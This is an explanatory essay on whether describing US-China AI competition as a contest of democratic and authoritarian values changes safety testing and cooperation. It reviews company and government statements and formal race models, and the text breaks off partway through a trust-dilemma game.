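# Does framing AI competition as a contest of values change safety behavior?

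## What does it mean to call AI competition a contest of values?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). Their governments and companies compete to build the most capable systems, sell them and put them to military use. One familiar way politicians and executives describe this competition is as a contest between democratic and authoritarian values. The worry is that a developer who thinks freedom is at stake may test less and release sooner. It is hard to establish whether this happens, because distrust between the two countries might lead developers to do the same without any talk of freedom.

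A plain example of the description comes from Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American company that makes the Claude models: "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." Changing the subject of the sentence gives two other common descriptions of the same competition:

- Our armed forces, not the enemy's, must lead in AI development and deployment.
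- American companies, not Chinese ones, must lead in AI development and deployment.

All three versions urge the same country to stay ahead of the same rival. What varies is the reason.

### The frames

Anthropic's sentence uses the values frame, which describes AI competition as a struggle over which political values will prevail. The version about armed forces uses the security frame, which describes the competition as a matter of military power and national defence. The version about companies uses the dominance frame, which describes the competition as a contest for market share and technological leadership in which political values play little part.

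One way to tell the frames apart is to ask what would end the speaker's concern. If China became a democracy, the reason in Anthropic's sentence would no longer apply. The military reason would apply for as long as the two armed forces opposed each other. The commercial reason would apply equally to a competitor from Japan or Germany.

Few speakers use only one frame. The same Anthropic paper warns that frontier AI "will shape the future military balance", and one of the fronts of competition it lists is whose AI systems the world economy will run on. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House began with President Trump's order to enhance America's "global dominance". A few lines later, it promised that AI "built on democratic principles" would prevail over the "autocratic, authoritarian AI" of the Chinese Communist Party. A single label for a whole document is therefore usually too coarse,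 and it makes more sense to look at the reason a speaker gives for each demand.

Framing AI competition as a contest of values also doesn't determine which policies someone supports. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, summarised a newspaper article by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that there was "no third option" besides a democratic future and an authoritarian one. Altman's proposals included far more data centers and power plants, which would speed up development, and international bodies to set norms for AI, which might slow it down.

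Any of the three frames can be combined with the race narrative, the claim that two countries are racing and the first to arrive wins something lasting. The prize is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which mentions no values. Anthropic uses the values frame but objects to the word "race", arguing that it suggests a finish line when the competition will continue. So a speaker can use either the values frame or the race narrative without the other, and evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the other.

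Studies that count frames in the press have not drawn these distinctions. *Mainframes*, a study by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 for any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, military or otherwise. A larger follow-up, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles for mentions of AI within 20 characters of terms such as "Sputnik", "arms race", "rivalry" or "strategic advantage". None of the terms it lists refers to a political value. Both studies measure talk of competition in general, so a rise in their counts could come from any of the three frames.

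More usefully here, CSET's researchers also coded whether each mention was meant to motivate a change, explain the state of the world, or criticise the frame itself. A journalist who reports that officials see a struggle between democracy and autocracy is explaining, while a senator who says the same thing to defeat a testing law is motivating. Only the motivating use has an obvious way to affect safety.

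### Safety behavior and the systems it concerns

Safety behavior means what developers and states do to limit accidents and loss of control. It includes testing a model before release, delaying the release if the tests go badly, disclosing the results, and making rules or agreements that require these things. Safety cooperation means rivals acting jointly to reduce a shared danger, through anything from an incident hotline to a treaty.

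Release speed alone is a poor measure of whether a company has cut safety. A company can release a model early because training went well, without cutting safety, or skip half its tests and still release on schedule. Deregulation alone is also a poor measure, since a government can loosen copyright law or building permit rules for data centers without changing any safety rules.

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable systems at any given time, which take huge numbers of specialised chips to train. Some developers keep these models on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. As Anthropic points out, users who have the parameters can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. A foreign government or company can also build on an open-weight model without asking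 its maker. The United States and China are the main competitors because, according to Anthropic, only they have well-resourced laboratories working at or near the frontier. oiip, an Austrian institute for international politics, reaches a similar view, arguing that AI production depends on a stack of layers, many of them near-monopolies, and that no other state can realistically secure independent access to every layer. American models are some months ahead of the best Chinese ones, a gap small enough for either side to worry about the other's next release.

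### Three claims

The deployment claim is that the values frame makes developers release models sooner and with less testing, and makes governments weaken or abandon safety rules. Several critics make similar arguments. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned of corner-cutting on safety and governance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI firms use talk of an arms race to resist regulation at home. But these critics write mainly about racing or national security rather than democracy, so they could be right even if the values frame has no effect of its own.

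The deployment claim would gain support if a company shortened its planned tests, or a government dropped a testing rule, and said this was because authoritarians must not get ahead. The evidence would be much stronger if a similar company or government faced the same rival, didn't talk about values, and kept its tests or testing rule. The claim would be weaker if competitors cut testing just as much when they used commercial or military language, or if their testing times followed other firms' release dates whatever anyone said about democracy.

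The cooperation claim is that the values frame crowds out joint work on safety. Critics again usually blame the broader idea of a race or competition. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in a newsletter on AI policy, blames the story of a race with China for creating mistrust that undermines international cooperation. Imbrie and colleagues thought that a press united around competition could hamper joint work on testing and safety. Framing the competition around values might plausibly make matters worse, because a government can trade concessions with a competitor but has trouble explaining to its voters why it is making deals with a regime it has called a threat to freedom.

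Strong evidence that the values framing hinders cooperation would be a government refusing an easy safety measure, one that served its own interests and exposed few secrets, because of the other regime's character. Talks that resumed once the rhetoric cooled, while military and trade disputes stayed the same, would also support the claim. Agreements signed while both sides were denouncing each other would count against it, as would talks that failed over inspections or spying, since those problems arise between rivals whatever their politics. An argument can use the values framing and still call for cooperation. Small Wars Journal's *The Code War* (2026) presents an American victory, with AI that carries democratic principles, as imperative for the spread of democracy, but it also urges Washington and Beijing to regulate the technology together.

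Value embedding means training or configuring a model so that its answers follow a particular state's political positions. The embedding claim is that the values frame gives states a justification for doing this to models they export. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, quotes the former senator Kyrsten Sinema, who predicted that China would program AI with Chinese values and wanted to "make sure that American values are the values of the world". Just Security reports a milder version of this argument from American think tanks, which argued that without good American open models, China could embed "authoritarian values" in the models developing countries adopt.

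The embedding claim would gain support if a state extended political requirements to models meant for foreigners and defended them by pointing to the rival's values. Finding political positions in an exported model is not enough. Chinese regulations require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", as Drexel notes, but a government that censors its newspapers would probably censor its chatbots even without a foreign rival. If the positions in exported models were only left over from domestic censorship, or if companies removed them to please customers abroad, the frame would explain very little.

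Any of the three claims can be false while the others are true, and Drexel's essay helps show why. Some American leaders assume that whoever builds the best AI will spread its way of life without trying. They treat the contest of values as a reason to hurry and see no need to build political values into the model. Others think values spread only if someone builds them in. A smaller group expects the moral character of AI to depend on rules that the two powers negotiate. All of these groups could sincerely endorse Anthropic's sentence, but they would act quite differently on safety.

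### Separating the frame from the rivalry

The central difficulty is that hostility between states leads to both harsh rhetoric and guarded behavior. A government that fears another will denounce it, hide its research, hurry its weapons programs and refuse to let the other side's inspectors in. Harsh rhetoric and little safety cooperation would therefore appear together even if the rhetoric had no effect.

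Rendall and colleagues describe how AI competition can create mutual fear without any talk of values. If the first country to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might dominate the rest, each side has reason to fear the other's progress, and each side's attempt to protect itself alarms the other. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, and it could arise between two democracies or two dictatorships.

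Military fear, secrecy and ordinary business competition are confounders, meaning that each could produce the effect credited to the values frame. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies. A company afraid of a domestic competitor has a strong incentive to release early, and may then cite China as the reason. Anthropic says that a neck-and-neck contest would push firms to release products without prudent safety measures. That pressure depends on how far the most advanced competitor is ahead of the next, which rhetoric about democracy does not change.

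Rhetoric may also deepen the rivalry. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes essays from a Cambridge University project whose contributors think the arms-race framing is powerful more because it becomes self-fulfilling than because it is accurate. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes the related point that people who race, and say they are racing, have not shown that going fast is good for them. If rhetoric persuades a country to start racing, a comparison that holds the rivalry fixed will miss that part of the harm. The frame's effect within a given rivalry is easier to estimate than its effect on the rivalry itself.

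Most cases that come to mind combine a strong rivalry with plenty of talk about values, or a weak rivalry with hardly any. To separate the effect of the talk from that of the rivalry, researchers need cases of strong rivalry with little such talk or weak rivalry with plenty, or else another method. Four kinds of evidence can help.

Washington's rivalry with Beijing continues from one president to the next, but a new administration may describe it differently. If safety rules weaken when officials adopt the values frame and recover when they drop it, while China's position stays much the same, the frame is more likely to be a cause. However, a new president also brings new advisers, donors and views on regulation, which could explain the same changes. Transformer describes the Biden and Trump administrations drawing opposite policies from the same race narrative, which is a reason for caution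 about inferring policy from rhetoric. Rhetoric also differs between the two countries at any one time. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* observes that China's official language has fewer exhortations about racing than America's.

Governments have long framed rivalries as democracy against dictatorship, including rivalries over technologies with very different military stakes. If safety suffered wherever they used this frame, that would be evidence that the frame has an effect, but if it suffered only where the technology was a weapon, military urgency would be the better explanation. This comparison is hard to make because there are few such rivalries, and the dangers of a warhead, a rocket and a language model have little in common.

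Framing AI competition as a contest of values cannot cause a decision that was already made. If officials plan to scrap a rule in spring and first mention authoritarian AI in autumn, the rhetoric is a justification, though it may still make the decision harder to reverse. Even when the rhetoric appears to come first, it may not have caused the decision, because a politician may start talking about values to prepare the public for a choice already made. Public speeches are also an imperfect record of what people believed and when, so dated drafts, minutes and private correspondence are better evidence where they exist.

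In a randomized experiment, a researcher can give people the same facts about the lead, the rival and the risk of an accident, randomly assign each person one of the three sentences above, and ask whether they would delay a release or share safety information. The groups should then not differ systematically in how hostile they already were. This is the cleanest way to isolate the effect of the wording, but the participants are seldom the people who run laboratories or negotiate treaties, and one paragraph on a screen is a poor substitute for years of speeches. The word "China" will also make many readers think of authoritarian government, so a message meant to be military or commercial can accidentally introduce the values frame. An experimenter can check for this by leaving the rival unnamed for some participants.

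## Who describes AI competition this way, and what do they want?

American fear of losing an AI race to China dates from 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national AI plan. The plan, quoted in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), called for China to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international AI competition, protect its national security, and become the world's primary leader in AI by 2030, with an industry worth $150 billion. These goals fit the security and dominance frames, and none of them is about spreading Chinese political values.

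Americans replied in much the same terms. Transformer recounts a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which Booz Allen, a defense contractor, and CSIS, a think tank, compared the contest with the space race. The New Yorker reports that Altman warned American intelligence officers the same year about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could compete. One of the officials came to see the warning as a sales pitch. After the Cambridge Analytica data scandal in 2018, Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, warned the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. So almost from the start, people used the race narrative to ask for public money and resist regulation, and their appeals would have worked about as well if China had been a democracy.

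In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, said that China's "plans, resources and progress" should concern all Americans. It recommended a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial developers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. After OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, some of Biden's officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and that the first country to build it might gain lasting dominance.

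Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, recalls that the leading AI laboratories had promised benefits for all of humanity, but within about two years were describing an existential competition between nations and between values. Altman had been one of the main proponents of the earlier message, but in 2024 he offered readers a choice between a democratic future and an authoritarian one, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published widely read essays calling for democracies to stay ahead. Werner argues that the change was partly practical, because rivalry with China was about the only argument that could still persuade both American parties to spend government money.

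### OpenAI's submission to the White House

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public for ideas for an AI Action Plan. The federal research office NITRD, which published the replies, says the plan is meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". OpenAI restated that goal as a victory for democracy in its reply, dated March 13 and signed by its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane.

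OpenAI defined "democratic AI" by three principles:

- a free market with fair competition
- freedom for developers and users to work with AI as they see fit, provided they follow common-sense safety standards and are accountable when they don't
- no government use of AI to amass power, control citizens or coerce other states.

Much of this definition is about how lightly a government regulates business. The company also wanted to protect people's freedom to benefit from AGI against both autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". Pairing them makes ordinary regulation look like a threat to freedom, even a safety rule that an elected legislature passed.

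OpenAI then made five groups of requests and brought China into every one.

| What OpenAI asked for | How China came into the argument |
|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws, including laws on the security of frontier models, for companies that work voluntarily with the federal government | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones |
| Easier exports to countries that commit to democratic AI principles | China and its allies would get no access to "democratic AI systems" |
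| Freedom to train models on copyrighted material | Chinese developers will use the material whatever the law says |
| Tax credits, loans and faster permits for data centers and power lines | Investors' money would otherwise go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party |
| Faster government adoption of AI | China has ambitious targets for using AI in its administration and armed forces |

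Only the export request depends on the values frame, since it would sort countries partly by their commitment to democratic principles. The copyright argument is commercial, although OpenAI warned that if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones did not, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI". A democratic China with weak copyright law would have the same advantage. The argument about state laws doesn't depend on China's political system either. This request bears most directly on safety, and OpenAI named SB 1047, a Californian bill on safety testing, as the kind of law it wanted relief from.

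Lehane gave a fuller account in Brunswick Review's *A Race for the World*, an interview from early 2025. Asked whether the choice between democratic and autocratic AI was really so stark, he said that about $175 billion in infrastructure funding was waiting for investment and would go either to American-backed projects or to Chinese-backed ones. He called democratic values "inherent superpowers" and remarked that national security "tends to galvanize Democrats and Republicans". But he thought the United States would keep its lead only if Washington and the states both helped set rules for AI, with Washington handling the safety of frontier systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Chris Lehane* (2025) reports that by March he was saying the need to stay competitive infused every debate about AI regulation.

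The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #11*, called the opening of the March submission "full jingoism". By contrast, he thought Anthropic's reply to the same request was unambitious but thoughtful in its details.

### From democracy to dominance

While OpenAI was writing about democracy, the new administration was moving away from it as the reason for staying ahead. A series of statements shows the change:

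- On January 15, 2025, in his farewell address, President Biden warned that AI could create new threats "unless safeguards are in place". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes this alongside his insistence that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing it.
- On January 23, President Trump signed an order to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance". Its stated purposes were human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.
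- In February, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that AI must not be "co-opted into a tool for authoritarian censorship", as Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* reports.
- In July, the administration published its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, the first line describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.
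- In 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

Bessent's sentence is the clearest example of the dominance frame. "Any nation" includes Britain and Japan, so a democratic China would not have satisfied him. The administration had not dropped the values frame altogether. Vance used it in his speech, though he also warned against excessive regulation.

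One reason for the change is that several of Trump's advisers didn't expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. If nobody is about to build AGI, winning has to mean something else, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said it meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Money probably mattered too. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that American technology companies had exhausted the profits available under export controls and were looking for customers abroad.

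The contrast with the previous administration is smaller than it can seem. Transformer quotes Axios reporters who found, in private conversations, that Biden's senior officials were preoccupied with stopping China from "beating us to the AI punch". Members of Congress from both parties also often left political values out of their arguments about AI competition. Lawfare quotes the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer warning that a country behind on AI would fall behind "economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally". His Republican colleague Ted Cruz wanted to beat China by avoiding European-style regulation.

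The AI companies were slower to change, and for more than a year some of them talked about democracy while the government talked mainly about dominance. In June 2025 OpenAI was still contrasting democratic AI with China's "autocratic version", this time to argue for more power generation. Anthropic used the values frame throughout its 2026 policy paper.

### Who gains from the race narrative

*When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how technology companies and their allies shaped American policy towards China. Ó hÉigeartaigh studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Liu is a journalist who set out the paper's argument in Transformer. Her material includes newspaper advertisements, industry white papers, testimony to Congress, lobbying campaigns and government contracts. She describes several groups that used the race narrative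 to ask for different things.

Defense companies wanted the military to buy more AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir, which supplies AI to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

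Developers and investors wanted fewer rules. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against SB 1047, and a group funded by Meta bought advertisements about protecting America's "competitive edge". In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million. The fund opposes policies that it says would help China gain "global AI superiority".

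Companies disagreed most openly about chip exports. Anthropic and Nvidia both wanted the United States to win, but Anthropic, which expected powerful AI soon, wanted tighter export controls so that China could not build it first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, called the controls misguided and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the arms-race story is now also a way to win government support for American AI firms. Other researchers hold companies less responsible for the story. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, attributes it largely to state actors and pundits. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that policymakers and most think tanks in Washington have adopted a winner-takes-all view.

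Profiting from the narrative is weak evidence that someone doesn't believe it. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Readers could see the essay as marketing for the fund, but someone who sincerely expected what the essay predicts would have made the same investments.

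A story that changes with the audience is better evidence of opportunism. Two years before he warned the Senate about Chinese competition, Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square as part of an effort to win over the Chinese government. Even this isn't conclusive, since he may have changed his mind. Liu's examples are also limited because they come from people who did invoke China. To find out how far self-interest drives the rhetoric, a researcher would also have to look at companies that stood to gain from it but kept quiet.

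The critics' motives can also be questioned. Transformer's main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funded CSET and the think tank RAND and once gave OpenAI $30 million. Liu says CSET and RAND helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on China. Transformer discloses its connection to the foundation. Liu's account should not be dismissed over this funding, nor Wang's over a government contract.

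### Sincere advocates

Some advocates of the values frame have little obvious to gain from an AI company's success. *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World* (Boston Global Forum, 2025) summarises an April 2025 speech by Mark Kennedy, who directs the Wahba Institute for Strategic Competition. He described a widening divide between democratic and authoritarian technology, and a competition over models of government as well as technology. His first recommendation was to strengthen alliances. People with no financial stake in AI can share the underlying fear Drexel describes, that as AI comes to affect people's health, finances and children's education, Chinese systems could carry the norms of a government that watches its citizens and suppresses dissent.

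People who describe AI competition this way can both believe what they say and profit from it. Werner thinks venture capitalists and companies that sell to the military are mostly motivated by profit, but that Altman's and Amodei's early writings show a deep conviction that AI is a winner-takes-all contest. Werner opposes the rhetoric but also believes that AI is too powerful for rivals to have the advantage. Rendall and colleagues similarly think some advocates probably believe what they say, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. They compare the technology industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups that had privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign dangers.

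It matters for safety whether people who use this framing believe it. A lobbyist who talks about democracy to get a data center permit has no reason to take extra risks once the permit arrives, but an executive who believes that a Chinese victory would end political freedom might accept a greater chance of an accident to prevent it.

### Is China racing too?

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in an earlier paper, *The most dangerous fiction*, and argues that the race to superintelligence is largely an American invention. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that US-associated actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. He reasons that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he sees only one country's companies trying. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him as finding it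 plausible that AI could one day give the leader a permanent advantage, but he denies that China is acting on that idea.

He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that the country's top leaders had not made it a national target. They said the government was encouraging businesses to adopt AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports. Transformer adds that the main national strategy for this, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. The five-year plan published in March 2026 does mention general AI, but commits only to "explore development paths" towards it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and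 the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* cites a Chinese expert who also saw some interest in AGI but didn't think it was driving Party policy.

A good deal of evidence, however, suggests that the contest is real. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's has called it the company's primary objective. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI and robotics, and reports that Beijing had warned leading AI figures against travelling to the United States. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) attributes China's progress to a broad national effort that includes state-backed industrial policy. Official talk of leadership continued after the 2017 plan. At a study session in October 2018, Xi Jinping told China to occupy "the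 high ground in critical and core AI technologies". Ó hÉigeartaigh himself, writing with Cave that year, thought the rhetoric of a race partly reflected real changes in strategy, including China's ambitions for global leadership. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers.

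These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "race" can mean competing for technological leadership or trying to build superintelligence first. China's government is plainly competing for technological leadership, as it has said since 2017, but the evidence that it is racing to build superintelligence before the United States is much weaker. Chinese companies do have that ambition, but they have had far less money to pursue it than American ones. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. A secretive government's public plans may not fully reveal its intentions, and Chinese advisers could change their minds about AGI as models improve. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could persuade Beijing to join one.

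### China's own description

In international settings, Chinese officials talk about AI for all and object to what they call a "Cold War mentality". At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang announced a governance plan that called for "global solidarity", as quoted in The Wire China, to develop AI while keeping it safe, reliable, controllable and fair. Earlier that year, Chinese AI specialists, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes and proposed international cooperation to prevent substantial risks.

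Chinese officials appeal to solidarity and fairness, and they contrast China as the country that shares with the United States as the one that excludes. This is a moral comparison, but it isn't a values frame, because that requires a struggle between political systems and Chinese officials deny that there should be one. They object to American conduct. If Washington lifted its export controls and stopped forming technology alliances against China, most of their complaint would disappear, even though the United States would still be a democracy. Anthropic objects to authoritarian government, so its objection to China would remain after a similar change of policy in Beijing.

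China also stands to gain from how it describes AI competition. The government supports open-weight models, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point out that it benefits commercially and earns goodwill when developers around the world build on them. Appealing for AI without blocs is also useful to China because American policy is trying to keep it from getting the best chips. The message also differs by audience. Li spoke of solidarity to an international conference, while Xi told the Party's own leaders at a study session to seize the high ground.

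## Why might a contest of values make a competitor accept more risk?

How much extra risk a competitor would accept to stop a rival from winning depends on how bad the rival's victory looks, how close the rival is, and what the competitor expects the rival to do. Researchers have studied this with simple games that don't represent the values frame directly. Each game includes a number for how much a competitor would hate to lose, and in them the frame can matter only by changing that number or how much competitors trust each other.

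### A race between two teams

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 Oxford University report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

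Each team gets:

- 1 if it wins and its AI is safe
- 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI is safe
- 0 if there is a disaster.

Enmity, e, is how much worse a team rates a rival's safe victory than its own. The team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader has chosen safety level s. The difference in their capability is the lead. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI is safe with probability s, and the follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e). To overtake, the follower must give up enough precautions to cover the lead, which puts its own safety level just under s − lead. Since it then wins, its expected payoff is also just under s − lead.

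The follower stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − lead, which simplifies to s ≤ lead/e. The leader wants to take as many precautions as it can and still win, so it chooses s = lead/e, or 1 if lead/e exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, explaining that at this level the follower's gain from winning doesn't make up for the extra danger.

With a lead of 0.2, the formula gives these results:

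| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster | Follower's expected payoff, staying behind or overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |

The technology and the lead are the same in every row, so enmity alone takes the risk from nothing to 80%. (A longer lead would reduce the risk in the last two rows, which is the basis of the argument that a large lead buys time for safety.)

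These percentages depend on how much speed a team gains by dropping precautions, which nobody knows for real AI systems, so they aren't forecasts. The direction of the effect is more reliable. Armstrong and colleagues also average over all possible leads. If two teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, and each knows the other's capability, the resulting formula gives a 67% chance of disaster at e = 1 and 42% at e = 0.5.

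### The follower's enmity

Only the follower's enmity matters in this derivation, because the leader's drops out of the algebra. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this difference, since they give every team the same enmity. Even a leader with no enmity would cut safety to avoid being overtaken, because it can win while still taking more precautions than the follower would.

American developers are ahead of Chinese ones, so in this model it is Chinese horror at an American victory, not American horror at a Chinese one, that makes the leading American laboratory less careful. American rhetoric could still do harm by adding to Chinese horror. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that Americans who want to race give China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. One of its examples is Amodei's hope that democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority"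 and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. But the nearest follower of an American laboratory is often another American laboratory, whose enmity has little to do with authoritarianism.

The leader's own enmity matters again if the leader isn't sure it is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also consider the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team must therefore weigh its own dislike of losing against the danger of hurrying. With two teams and the same range of capabilities as before, the risk of disaster is 50% when enmity (e) is 1 and zero when it is 0.5.

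At maximum enmity, the risk is lower when competitors lack information (50%) than when they have it (67%). Hostility that also made rivals hide their progress would therefore raise the risk through enmity and lower it through secrecy. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also find that information about a rival has opposing effects, partly because states that discover they are far apart compete less.

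Models also differ on the effect of mild hostility. In the table, an enmity of 0.2 does no damage because the lead is big enough to offset it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the race over time and also finds something like a threshold. A moderately hostile state that is behind waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, while a very hostile one that is close behind is willing to gamble. By contrast, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each country a security payoff equal to its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and any positive multiple drives safety work down towards the minimum. If there is a threshold, a little more talk about authoritarian AI could have no effect on safety for years, then suddenly have a large one once hostility crosses the threshold.

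### "Better dead than Red"

Enmity, e, can also be read as a tolerance for risk. Suppose a competitor must choose between a guaranteed win with a risk r of disaster and a safe win by its rival. If its own safe win is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0, the risky win is worth 1 − r on average. The rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, so the competitor accepts any risk smaller than e. A government with an enmity of 0.3 would accept up to a 30% chance of disaster.

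Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials in an AI race could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. They compare this reasoning to the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the other side was worse than risking nuclear war. Schmidt and Wang had both pressed for more military AI, so the warning comes from people who believe the rivalry is real.

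A team that took the slogan literally would have an enmity above 1, because it would consider its rival's victory worse than death. Armstrong and colleagues mention that possibility but leave it out of their model. Including it would make no difference in the two-team race, because the follower is already willing to give up every precaution at e = 1. But a real government that hated its rival that much might turn to sabotage or war. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, allows for sabotage and finds that, in a single round, the United States and China would end up sabotaging each other even though both economies would grow faster if they cooperated.

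But officials can accept large risks without meaning the slogan literally. By the calculation above, an enmity of just over 0.1 is enough to justify a 10% chance of disaster, and an official with that much enmity could still much prefer defeat to extinction. Most governments probably would prefer defeat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models defeat by a rival state and a catastrophe as equally bad, but says that this is probably unrealistic and that states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs.

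Hostility to an enemy's values doesn't always make people willing to take high risks. As Hendrycks and colleagues recount, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Compton despised the Nazis but said it was better to accept slavery under them than to risk ending humanity.

In an example from Katzke and Futerman, whether the United States builds superintelligence depends on how bad its officials think Chinese military dominance would be. Suppose they think an American superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, and that if the United States doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will go ahead, because a 20% chance of the first is worse than a 10% chance of the second. With the same probabilities,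 holding back is the better choice if they consider Chinese dominance less than half as bad and expect China to keep its system under control.

Katzke and Futerman also question how much an American victory would be worth to someone who cares about democracy. A superintelligence that could overpower foreign armies would also give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States, which would make a coup much easier. If winning might end democracy too, victory is less of an improvement over defeat for the people who find the values frame most persuasive.

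### How much trust does safety take?

In the two-team race, each side is trying to get ahead. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is better described as a trust dilemma, in which both sides would rather hold back together but each will race if it expects the other to. A made-up two-choice game shows how the values frame could matter in a trust dilemma. The table gives one competitor's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles swapped.

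| | Rival is safe | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor is safe | 10 | L |
| Competitor rushes | 8 | 4 |

L is the competitor's payoff for being safe while the rival rushes. If the competitor thinks the rival will be safe with probability p, being safe is worth 10p + L(1 − p) and rushing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p). Being safe is the better choice when p is at least (4 − L)/(6 − L).

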